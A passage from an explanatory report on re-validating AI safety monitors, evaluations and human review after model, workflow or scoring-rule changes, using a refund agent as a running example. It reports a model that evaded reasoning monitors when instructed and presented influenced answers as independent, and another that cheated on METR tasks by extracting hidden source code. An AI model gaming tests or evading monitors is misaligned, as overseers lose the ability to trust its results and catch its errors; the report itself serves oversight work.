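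Shire and Kim tested this check on 156 cases, using probes at many layers of the first phase's models. It flagged 92% of the damaged cases and cleared 90% of the undamaged ones. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the damaged cases. A general statistical test for any change in the scores flagged 97% of the damaged cases but cleared only 54% of the undamaged ones. Counting flags worked about as well as the estimate, flagging 94% of the damaged cases and clearing 89% of the undamaged ones, so an operator can reasonably start with the count.

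If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can reset the threshold by sorting the new model's scores for the stored harmless requests and picking the score that 1% of the requests reach. For 1,000 requests, this is the tenth-highest score. In all nine cells of the first phase, this method returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a slightly stricter rule that comes with a guarantee. If k of the n harmless cases set off the alarm and the target rate is ε, they require

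(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

With 1,000 stored cases and a 1% target, the threshold can flag nine of them instead of 10. The false-alarm rate will then average no more than 1% over many samples of this size, provided that the stored and live cases come from the same distribution. After a swap, the old model's scores may not follow the same distribution as the new model's, so the operator has to calculate new scores for the stored cases.

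The stored requests must also come from the customers the agent now serves, including any business customers the retailer has since admitted. A corrupted reference set can make the reset ineffective, so the operator should control who can change that set.

Some operators may prefer a threshold that flags the same share of live traffic as before, since this requires no stored collection. But this method works badly if the share of harmful traffic changes at the same time. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share from 1% to 5%, the threshold moved so far that the probes caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. If the retailer faced a wave of fraud during an update, this method would make the monitor less sensitive when it was most useful.

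Resetting the threshold does not always restore the detection rate. After the Mistral 7B update, the probe caught 62.6% of harmful prompts at the new threshold on one of the two sets of prompts, down from 71.3% before it.

The stored-request method also works best when the monitor checks only the request, because a harmless request stays harmless whichever model handles it. The refund monitor has to catch the agent's mistakes too. If the new model wrongly pays a refund on a request that the old one handled correctly, an alarm is correct. Staff therefore need to know whether the new model's decisions were correct before they count the monitor's flags as false alarms. If they used the same requests in the parallel run, they will already have scored those decisions.

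### When the probe ranks cases badly

A new threshold can't fix a probe that no longer separates harmful cases from harmless ones. Duan measured how often updates cause this failure in two models, using four kinds of probe that detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that warrant refusal. Duan froze the probes, applied up to 12 updates to each model, and measured AUROC again in 2,520 cells.

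Some of the updates were quantisations, which store a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. These rarely harmed the probes. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cells and never dropped below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable probe. Fine-tuning harmed the probes much more often. With three fine-tuning methods, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cells and ended below 0.70 in about 14%.

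Results also varied by kind of probe, with AUROC falling by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for personal information but only 8% for refusals. An operator should therefore test each monitor separately. Duan recommends checking monitors after any fine-tuning, with lighter spot checks after quantisation. The 2,520 cells come from only 21 combinations of model and update, which limits how far the results generalise.

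Duan tests whether the probe still ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, while Shire and Kim test whether the alarm still goes off at the intended rate. When Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria to their 18 cells, none counted as stale, although the threshold had failed in 11. Conversely, a probe could still flag 1% of harmless requests but catch far fewer harmful ones because its ranking had deteriorated.

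The two studies disagree about how much fine-tuning harms the ranking. Shire and Kim's own fine-tuned models lost a median of about 0.009 in AUROC, compared with 0.037 in Duan's main fine-tuning group. The studies used different models, data and tasks, and nobody has established which of these differences explains the gap.

Even a badly damaged probe may be repairable. Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still there. Realignment is a repair that takes fewer resources. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a formula that converts the new internal states into the old form. In a separate test of 216 cells, it repaired all 111 that needed it, although Duan counted recovering half the lost AUROC as a success.

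Shire and Kim found that realignment often left the threshold wrong. With one common way of fitting the formula, the false-positive rate still differed from its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. Operators therefore still have to set the threshold again after realigning or retraining a probe.

### Monitors that read written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search this text for signs of trouble. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". A new model may write out less of its reasoning, or write it in a way that is harder to interpret.

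OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performed a task, and a second model then answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The second model saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or everything.

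Monitors that read only the reasoning and monitors that read everything generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only actions and answers did better with Astra, but they were still less effective than monitors that could read the reasoning.

Most of the loss occurred because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none, which left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer passages of similar length. The gap remained in one set of health questions, where OpenAI had made a change that influenced Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning presented them as independent conclusions.

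OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and Astra sometimes succeeded. This does not show that Astra misbehaves more often in ordinary use, and in OpenAI's other tests it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But if Astra did misbehave, a monitor would have less evidence for detecting it.

Customers may see even less of Astra's reasoning than OpenAI does. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. The institute also found more phrases with unclear meaning in Astra's raw reasoning. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

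Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes safety experts' fear that other companies will copy and extend Astra's design until humans can't read their models' reasoning at all. This may not happen, but an operator whose only monitor relies on written reasoning should plan for the possibility.

Suppose the refund monitor looks for statements such as "the receipt is missing, but I'll approve this anyway". If the new model approves the refund without writing that down, lowering the threshold won't help, because the statement isn't there to detect. Before the swap, the operator can compare how often each model writes little or no reasoning, and test how many known harmful cases the monitor catches from the reasoning alone, from the actions alone and from both. If the reasoning has become less useful, the monitor may need to read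 payment records and customer histories instead.

### Discarding the old behavioural baseline

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a stricter response for financial companies. Their monitor converts each piece of written reasoning into a list of numbers, then averages the lists from a set of approved runs to get a baseline. It raises an alarm when the average for recent live runs moves too far from that baseline.

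In Narayanan and Nagaraj's procedure, the company suspends the agent when the provider releases a new model version, and discards the baseline and the stored record of recent runs. It then validates the agent again, builds a new baseline and calculates a new alarm threshold. The agent goes back into service only if it passes validation, with no exceptions for the two highest-risk tiers.

They are right that the old baseline is a poor basis for alarms about a new model. The monitor may report drift just because the new model writes more briefly, even if every decision is the same. But the company should keep the old figures and test cases, because checks like Shire and Kim's compare old scores with new ones. Whether it must suspend the agent or can restrict it while testing is a separate decision.

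The evidence for the scheme is a simulation of 17 agents with artificial data and no real language model. The simulation did not include a change of model version, but it revealed an easy mistake in setting a new threshold. The baseline averaged 500 runs and each live check averaged 100. A common way to set the threshold is to split the 500 runs into two halves and measure how far apart their averages are. An average of 100 runs is noisier than an average of 250, so this threshold was too tight and flagged healthy agents about 90% of the time instead of 5%. Drawing samples of 500 and 100 from the approved runs fixed the problem.

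### An order of work

The operator should first check the alarm rate on harmless cases, because this check takes the least work and needs few or no new labels. It can run the check before the swap if it controls the date, and otherwise as soon as it learns of the change. For example, the refund monitor might flag 34 of 1,000 stored harmless requests with the new model, up from 10 with the old one.

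Next, it should measure detection on labelled harmful cases. It can't take all of these from the monitor's past alarms, because the old monitor caught all of those. Some should come from customer complaints, random audits and requests that staff write for the purpose. It should also include harmful errors from the parallel run, in case the new model makes different kinds of mistakes. Suppose the monitor now catches 170 of 200 such cases, up from 160.

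The monitor is also flagging more than three times as many harmless requests, so the higher detection rate does not show that it has improved. When the operator resets the threshold to flag 10 of the 1,000 again, detection falls to 124 of 200, or 62%. If the $200 ceiling assumes that the monitor catches at least 70%, a reset is not enough, and the operator has to realign or retrain the probe or give the monitor more informative input. The operator should then set the threshold on harmless cases not used for training and measure the detection and false-alarm rates again.

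## What must be measured again when the workflow changes but the model does not?

A system can get worse even if its model stays the same. The supplier might change a setting, or the operator might shorten the prompt, clear the agent's memory more often or show reviewers fewer cases. After such a change, the operator has to measure the whole deployed system again.

### One model, two scores

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions.

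ARC Prize runs every developer's models in its Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the model can continue.

The two headline scores also used different reasoning efforts, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The 62.7% came from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". Comparing scores at the same setting isolates the effect of the harness:

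| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Raising the effort from low to max added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point in the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra had almost no room to improve. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be noise, but the gaps between the columns are much too large to be noise.

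OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move, with a shrinking record of what it had tried. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

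Both of Astra's scores are valid for the conditions under which they were measured, but comparing scores from different conditions can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in The Next Web's own coverage. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Similarly, an operator who changes the refund agent's memory and then compares its results with last year's baseline could credit or blame the model for the effect of the memory change.

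### Faults outside the model

Developers have published several accounts of quality losses they traced to prompts, settings or serving software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the servers that run its Claude models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to the company's coding agent in spring 2026. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* includes xAI's account of its chatbot's offensive posts in July 2025.

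| Start | Cause | Effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2025 | An xAI code update brought old instructions back into Grok's prompt | Offensive posts on X | 16 hours later |
| 5 August 2025 | Anthropic's software sent some requests to the wrong servers | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | Fix began on 4 September |
| 25 August 2025 | Anthropic misconfigured some servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers | 2 September |
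| 4 March 2026 | Anthropic cut Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found it less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March 2026 | A bug deleted earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions | Forgetful, repetitive work | 10 April |
| 16 April 2026 | Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its messages short | Lower coding scores | 20 April |

Anthropic tests its systems heavily, yet these faults got through, partly because a fault can affect a small share of traffic. The routing error of August 2025 affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, then 16% in its worst hour, after a routine load-balancing change. If a similar fault tripled the refund agent's error rate on 0.8% of requests, the overall rate would rise from 2% to 2.03%. At 16% of requests, it would reach 2.64%, an increase that a test of 1,000 cases would usually miss. The affected customers would still notice,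 particularly because Anthropic's system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

The test cases can also leave out the condition that causes the fault. The bug of March 2026 affected only sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. A retailer whose test cases are all short, unbroken conversations would miss a similar bug in the refund agent, though customers often leave to look for a receipt and return the next day. Anthropic's staff were also less likely to notice the bug because many of them used different builds of Claude Code from the public one (InfoQ, 2026). The operator should therefore run its tests through the same route that customers use and include some long and interrupted conversations.

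OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports no single large cause for users' complaints about its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI found slightly worse performance on some older hardware, and a token-selection bug that made the model switch languages in under 0.25% of sessions. Tests ruled out two months of prompt changes as a cause. The team also found that Codex did worse the more often a session went through compaction. Compaction helped raise scores on ARC-AGI-3, but there it replaced a harness that threw old messages away. An operator can't assume a memory feature that helped on one kind of work will help on another.

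Customers can sometimes find evidence in their own records. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. The retailer could track something similar with little effort, such as how many account records the refund agent opens before it decides.

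### When the model and the workflow change together

Anthropic added the instruction to write short messages on the same day that it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so anyone who saw worse code that week could reasonably have blamed the model. Anthropic later tested the prompt with and without the instruction on both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. In one evaluation, the instruction lowered each model's score by 3%.

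The retailer can use the same design. Suppose it wants to install a new model and also give the agent a short summary of each customer's history in place of the full record. It tests all four combinations and gets these harmful-error rates:

| | Old workflow | New workflow |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| **New model** | 2.6% | 4.0% |

By itself, the new model adds 0.6 points and the new workflow removes 0.2. If the two effects simply added up, the rate with both changes would be 2.4%. It is 4.0%, and the difference is called the interaction:

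4.0 − 2.6 − 1.8 + 2.0 = 1.6 points

That is 160 harmful errors a month that could not be predicted from either change alone. Perhaps the old model opened the full record whenever a summary looked incomplete, while the new one relies on the summary.

If the retailer had tested each change separately, it could have approved both, because the new model raises the error rate by less than the one-point margin and the new workflow looks like an improvement. If it had compared only the old model and workflow with the new model and workflow, it would have seen the error rate double without learning why. With all four results, it can also see that the new workflow with the old model has the lowest error rate.

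Estimating an interaction takes many cases because the estimate combines the random error of four measurements. With 1,000 separate cases for each combination, the 95% interval around 1.6 points would run from about −0.4 to +3.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size, the retailer would need about 3,100 cases for each combination, or somewhat fewer if all four handle the same cases. The retailer can save work by first testing the completely new system against the completely old one. If the new system passes, the retailer can release it without knowing the effect of each change. It needs to test the other two combinations only if the new system fails.

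Each further change doubles the number of combinations, so four changes make 16, which is more than most operators can test. Ablation needs fewer tests. It starts with the new system and reverses one change at a time, so four changes need four extra tests. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's statement that it used ablations to find the lines of Grok's prompt responsible for the offensive posts. One of those lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending people.

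Ablation can miss a fault that has two sufficient causes, because reversing either one leaves the other in place. It also requires a complete list of changes, including removals. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround from the previous December because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a separate bug that sometimes made the software discard the most probable token.

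### Measuring human review

An operator can measure reviewers' work in much the same way as the agent's. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

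Suppose that staff read every refund decision before the payment goes out, and catch 80% of the harmful errors. With a 2% error rate, 0.4% of decisions are harmful errors that get through, or 40 a month. The retailer then saves money by showing staff a random quarter of the decisions. The rate that gets through is

error rate × (1 − share of errors seen × share of those caught) = 2% × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8) = 1.6%

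This is 160 errors a month, four times as many, although the agent and the reviewers are as good as before.

A monitor that picks out suspicious cases does much better than a random sample. If it flags 80% of the harmful errors and reviewers catch 80% of those, harmful errors still get through in 0.72% of cases, which is 72 errors a month, costing up to $14,400. The retailer's estimate of 40 errors and $8,000 assumed that reviewers corrected every error the monitor flagged.

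To check what share of wrong decisions the reviewers catch, the retailer can seed wrong decisions of known kinds into their ordinary queue and count how many they stop. It blocks the payments on these seeded errors whatever the reviewers decide. If the reviewers catch 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. If they catch 160 of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. The seeded errors should resemble those that the current system makes, and some can come from the retailer's latest parallel run. Seeding too many would make errors seem common and could keep reviewers more alert than usual. The retailer should also count how many correct refunds the reviewers stop, since someone who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

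Approval rates are much easier to collect but much harder to interpret. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions in a month, and 200 of them are harmful errors. Reviewers see 2,500 of the decisions, including 50 of the errors. They stop 40 of those 50 errors and approve the other 2,460 decisions they see.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate among reviewed decisions | 2,460 of 2,500 | 98.4% |
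| Share of all decisions that a person approved | 2,460 of 10,000 | 24.6% |
| Share of the errors they saw that reviewers caught | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| Share of all errors that reviewers caught | 40 of 200 | 20% |

A manager can't tell from a 98.4% approval rate whether the agent is good or the reviewers are careless, because reviewers who approved everything unread would score 100%. The rate also depends on which requests reviewers see. If the same people reviewed only the monitor's 258 flagged requests, 160 of them harmful, and again caught 80% of the harmful ones, their approval rate would be about 50%. A report on human review should therefore state how many requests reviewers saw, how those requests were chosen, and what share of seeded errors the reviewers caught.

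### Attention and skill

Reviewers' performance can decline even when their instructions stay the same. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises research on automation bias, the tendency to miss problems that an automated aid fails to flag and to follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. The research found this bias in experts as well as novices, and training had not prevented it. If the refund monitor starts missing a new kind of error, reviewers may well miss it too.

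People can also lose skills that they no longer use. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures done without it. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or less effort may explain part of the fall. Gan and Gan also cite a study of 126 airline pilots, in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well a pilot flew a manual approach than total flying experience. Neither group was reviewing an AI agent's decisions, but both results suggest that a catch rate measured when reviewers had plenty of practice may overstate the share of errors they catch a year later.

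Gan and Gan built a mathematical model in which a better automated checker can leave an organisation less prepared for it to fail. In one example, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% at the organisation with the weakest. But because its checker is so good, the first organisation stops paying for practice. When the checker first fails, its staff detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the organisation with the weakest checker. These figures come from chosen assumptions, not from a real workplace.

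Staff can recover some detection by becoming more suspicious. In the same illustration, accepting false alarms on 20% of harmless cases instead of 5% raises the detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%. The retailer's staff would then stop about 1,960 legitimate refunds a month instead of 490.

Some industries require regular practice to maintain skill. Gan and Gan describe the US rule for reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Nobody has established an equivalent minimum for people who review AI decisions, so the retailer would have to set one from its own tests.

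### Withdrawing the agent

A plan to pause the agent when something goes wrong relies on people being able to do its work. In *A-CPES*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose testing this in power-grid control with "unplug-the-agent" drills, in which the operator withdraws the agent and measures whether the staff on duty can take over within the usual time. They would require regular drills for the most autonomous agents, because staff lose the skill during long periods without trouble while the agent's performance figures still look good. They would also revalidate an agent's level of autonomy whenever its memory or tools change. They have not tested either proposal.

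The retailer could start safely with a day's stored requests, about 330, and ask staff to decide them without the agent or the monitor. It would record how long staff took to get started, how many requests they finished and how many harmful errors they made. It could then withdraw the agent from live requests for a morning, and restore it if the queue grew too long. Some drills should be unannounced, since staff who know the date can prepare.

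A drill can reveal a shortage of people as well as a loss of skill. If each request takes 10 minutes and the retailer has kept four reviewers working eight-hour days, they can clear 192 requests a day. The backlog would grow by about 140 a day and reach nearly 2,000 during a two-week pause. The retailer would need three more trained people to keep up, and it can't train them after the agent has stopped.

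## How can results be compared after the rules change?

An operator can measure a system carefully twice and still misread the trend if the rules changed in between. The operator might have changed what counts as a harmful error, the error rate it will accept, or how it scores or composes the test, for example by correcting a faulty answer key or adding harder cases.

A new definition or a new test changes the measurement, so the retailer can't compare earlier figures directly with later ones. A new acceptable level changes only whether the refund agent passes. If the agent made 20 harmful errors in 1,000 cases, or 2%, it passes under a 3% limit but fails if the retailer lowers the limit to 1.5%.

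### The same outputs under two rules

Suppose the retailer used to ignore mistakes of less than $10 and now decides to count them. Staff apply the new rule to the agent's stored decisions on the 1,000 test cases and find 35 errors instead of 20, although the decisions are the same. A new model then makes 30 errors under the new rule. A manager who compares 30 with the 20 in last year's report will think the new model is worse, but the fair comparison is with 35:

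30 − 20 = (35 − 20) + (30 − 35) = 15 − 5

The new rule added 15 errors and the new model removed five, a reduction that could easily be luck in 1,000 cases. If the two models' results differ on 45 cases, the 95% interval runs from 1.8 points better to 0.8 points worse. The worse end is still within the one-point margin, so the new model passes. It would seem to fail if staff compared its 30 errors under the new rule with the old model's 20 under the old rule.

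Staff should also score the new model under the old rule. They might find this:

| | Old rule (mistakes of $10 or more) | New rule (all mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 20 | 35 |
| **New model** | 24 | 30 |

The new model makes fewer mistakes overall but more large ones. If large mistakes cost $200 each and small ones $10, the new model's mistakes cost $4,860 and the old model's $4,150. The retailer can't convert its old figures with a single multiplier, because the new rule raises the old model's mistake count by 75% and the new model's by only 25%.

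The retailer should also reconsider any limit it set under the old rule. Under the new rule the old model's error rate is 3.5%, which exceeds a 3% maximum even though the agent behaves as it did before. A monthly alarm set at more than 31 errors would go off in about seven months out of 10. The retailer could keep the 3% maximum for large mistakes and set a separate limit for the total.

Stricter rules can change results a great deal. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that project maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified.

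### When to rescore and when to run the test again

To rescore old results, the retailer needs the raw outputs: each request, the agent's reply, its tool calls and the amount the agent paid. If the retailer stored only "harmful" or "not harmful" for each case, nobody can find the mistakes of less than $10.

Staff should rescore a sample under the old rule, in case their judgement has shifted. If last year's reviewers found 20 errors in the sample, and today's find 35 under the new rule but 23 under the old one, the new rule accounts for only 12 of the 15 extra errors, and the shift in judgement accounts for the other 3.

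Rescoring old results under a new rule is unfair when the rule changes the agent's instructions. Suppose the retailer cuts its return window from 30 days to 14. A refund that the agent approved on day 20 was correct under its old instructions, and counting it as an error would show only that the agent followed them. For a fair comparison, staff have to rerun the old model with the new instructions.

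In January 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI had to regrade old answers to one problem and rerun models on another. Both problems were in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that one problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the stored answers and gave five models credit. The other problem was worded incorrectly, so the old answers were to the wrong question. Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and two solved it. It did not rerun the weaker models, but the tier has 48 private problems, so this one could have added only about two percentage points to a model's score.

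### Overlap and the series break

METR publishes a widely followed measure called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also moved to different software for running the tests. The models were the same, but their horizons moved by very different amounts:

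| Model | Old series (minutes) | New series (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 1.5-fold in the old series and 1.8-fold in the new one, but comparing o3's figure from the old series with GPT-5's from the new one would suggest 2.3-fold growth. The doubling time since 2019 is about 196 days in both series. Since 2023, however, the horizon has doubled every 165 days in the old series and every 131 days in the new one, which is equivalent to 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

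METR could separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks because it ran some models on the same tasks with both the old and the new software. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. The differences were larger on the old tasks, but METR attributes a relatively small share of the revision to the software.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. It had run two models on the new tasks shortly before their developers retired them. METR joined the original estimates for the oldest models to the new series and marked those points on its chart.

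The retailer can create a similar overlap in its monthly checks by having staff score each month's 1,000 decisions under both rules for three months. From the stored test cases, it estimates that the new rule adds 1.5 percentage points to the error rate, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 2.5. If the same rate continued, three months of live decisions would narrow the interval to 1.1 to 2.0. The overlap would also show whether the gap between the rules stays steady, and it needs little extra work because most decisions are clearly right or clearly wrong under both.

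The retailer should then publish a notice of the series break, the point at which the earlier and later figures stop being directly comparable. The notice should give the date, the change, both sets of figures for the overlap period, and a list of the older results that staff have rescored. On a chart, the old line should end at the break and a new one should begin.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the old and new series available under separate labels and has a dated log of updates. Old figures can still remain in the text after a clearly labeled change. The page's Q&A puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes (137 minutes), which is close to the 138 minutes in the old series and far from the 214 minutes in the new one.

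### Changing the calculation

METR changed its figures again on 3 March 2026, this time without changing any tasks. To calculate a horizon, it fits a curve to a model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve too flat. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. To make this correction, METR only had to refit the curves to results it already had.

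Other reasonable choices affect the results as much as the mistake did. Claude Opus 4.6 has a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but it would be 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the better record on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Since a summary figure can get worse when the results improve, results should also be compared case by case.

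The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended even more on a scoring rule. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness, and it calculated the horizon in three ways:

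| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | — |

The middle figure is so uncertain because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

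The right figure for comparing Sol with earlier models is 11.3 hours, because METR scored those models under the same rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6. Comparing Sol's 270 hours with Opus 4.6's 12 would mostly measure the change of rule. Even the comparison under the same rule is imprecise, because the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

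### Facebook's violation rates

Online platforms have the same problem when they publish violation rates under rules they write themselves. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on what people may post and began removing less. It then reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States, while prevalence, its estimate of how often rule-breaking content appears, was "largely unchanged for most problem areas".

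This is weak evidence about hate speech, because Meta had changed the definition. Posts that the new policy permits don't count as violations, so prevalence could stay level even if people saw more of what the old policy banned. The Hans India's *Meta’s Policy Shift Sparks Surge in Harmful Content Across Facebook* reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of content under its hate-speech policy that quarter, the fewest since 2018. We can't tell from the total whether the drop reflects narrower rules, less effort to find violations or fewer hateful posts. The fall in mistakes is also ambiguous, since a platform that removes half as many posts with the same accuracy will make half as many mistaken removals.

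Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that bullying and harassment are a separate category from the rewritten hate-speech policy, which makes changes in their prevalence easier to interpret. Their prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. This rise may be real, although Meta attributes it to a spike in March.

SMEX, a digital-rights group, argues that small increases may hide larger ones because a looser enforcement system detects fewer violations. This is a strong objection to counts of removed posts, but a weaker one to prevalence if Meta estimates prevalence from a sample of everything people see, including content its systems didn't flag.

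To settle the question, Meta could take random samples of posts from before and after January 2025 and have reviewers label every post under both the old and new policies. It would need both samples because people may post different things once they know the rules have changed.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that Meta's next reports will use AI tools to help measure prevalence, which will cause another break in comparability. Unless Meta publishes results from the old and new methods labelling the same posts, readers won't know whether a change in the figures comes from the posts or the tools.

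### Changing the criteria after a failure

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes banning changes to the criteria within a cycle, to stop teams from loosening a test that their model has just failed. The ban is part of a scheme for software, firmware and circuit boards that AI agents help to build. The organisation freezes its requirements, pass marks, risk level and policies before testing starts. Staff may propose different criteria after a failure, but an authorised person must review the proposal and the organisation must validate it on cases it has held back. The new criteria then apply only to a future baseline.

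Suppose the refund agent's new model makes 35 errors when the limit is 31. Under Koch's rule, the retailer can't raise the limit to 40 and report a pass. To release the model anyway, it needs someone with authority to grant an exception for a fixed purpose and period, and it must record the result as "waived" instead of "pass". Someone reading the record a year later can then see that the model exceeded the limit in force at the time.

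Sometimes the test itself is wrong, and it seems unreasonable to keep using it. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), from a digital agency rather than Epoch, reports that the corrected problem set raised scores for all models but left their rankings mostly unchanged. If Epoch had left the faulty problems in until a later cycle, it would have kept publishing scores it knew were too low.

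Koch explicitly excludes incorrect requirements from the scheme, so the proposal doesn't answer this objection. A waiver would let the retailer release a model that had failed a faulty test, but the model's correct decisions would still be recorded as errors.

The best compromise is probably to correct factual faults at once and leave the acceptable level of harm alone until the next cycle. A grader that marks a correct refund as an error is wrong whichever model made the decision. The limit of 31 records how much harm the retailer had decided to accept, so it can't be factually wrong. Changing the definition of a harmful error is also a choice about what matters, so it should usually wait too.

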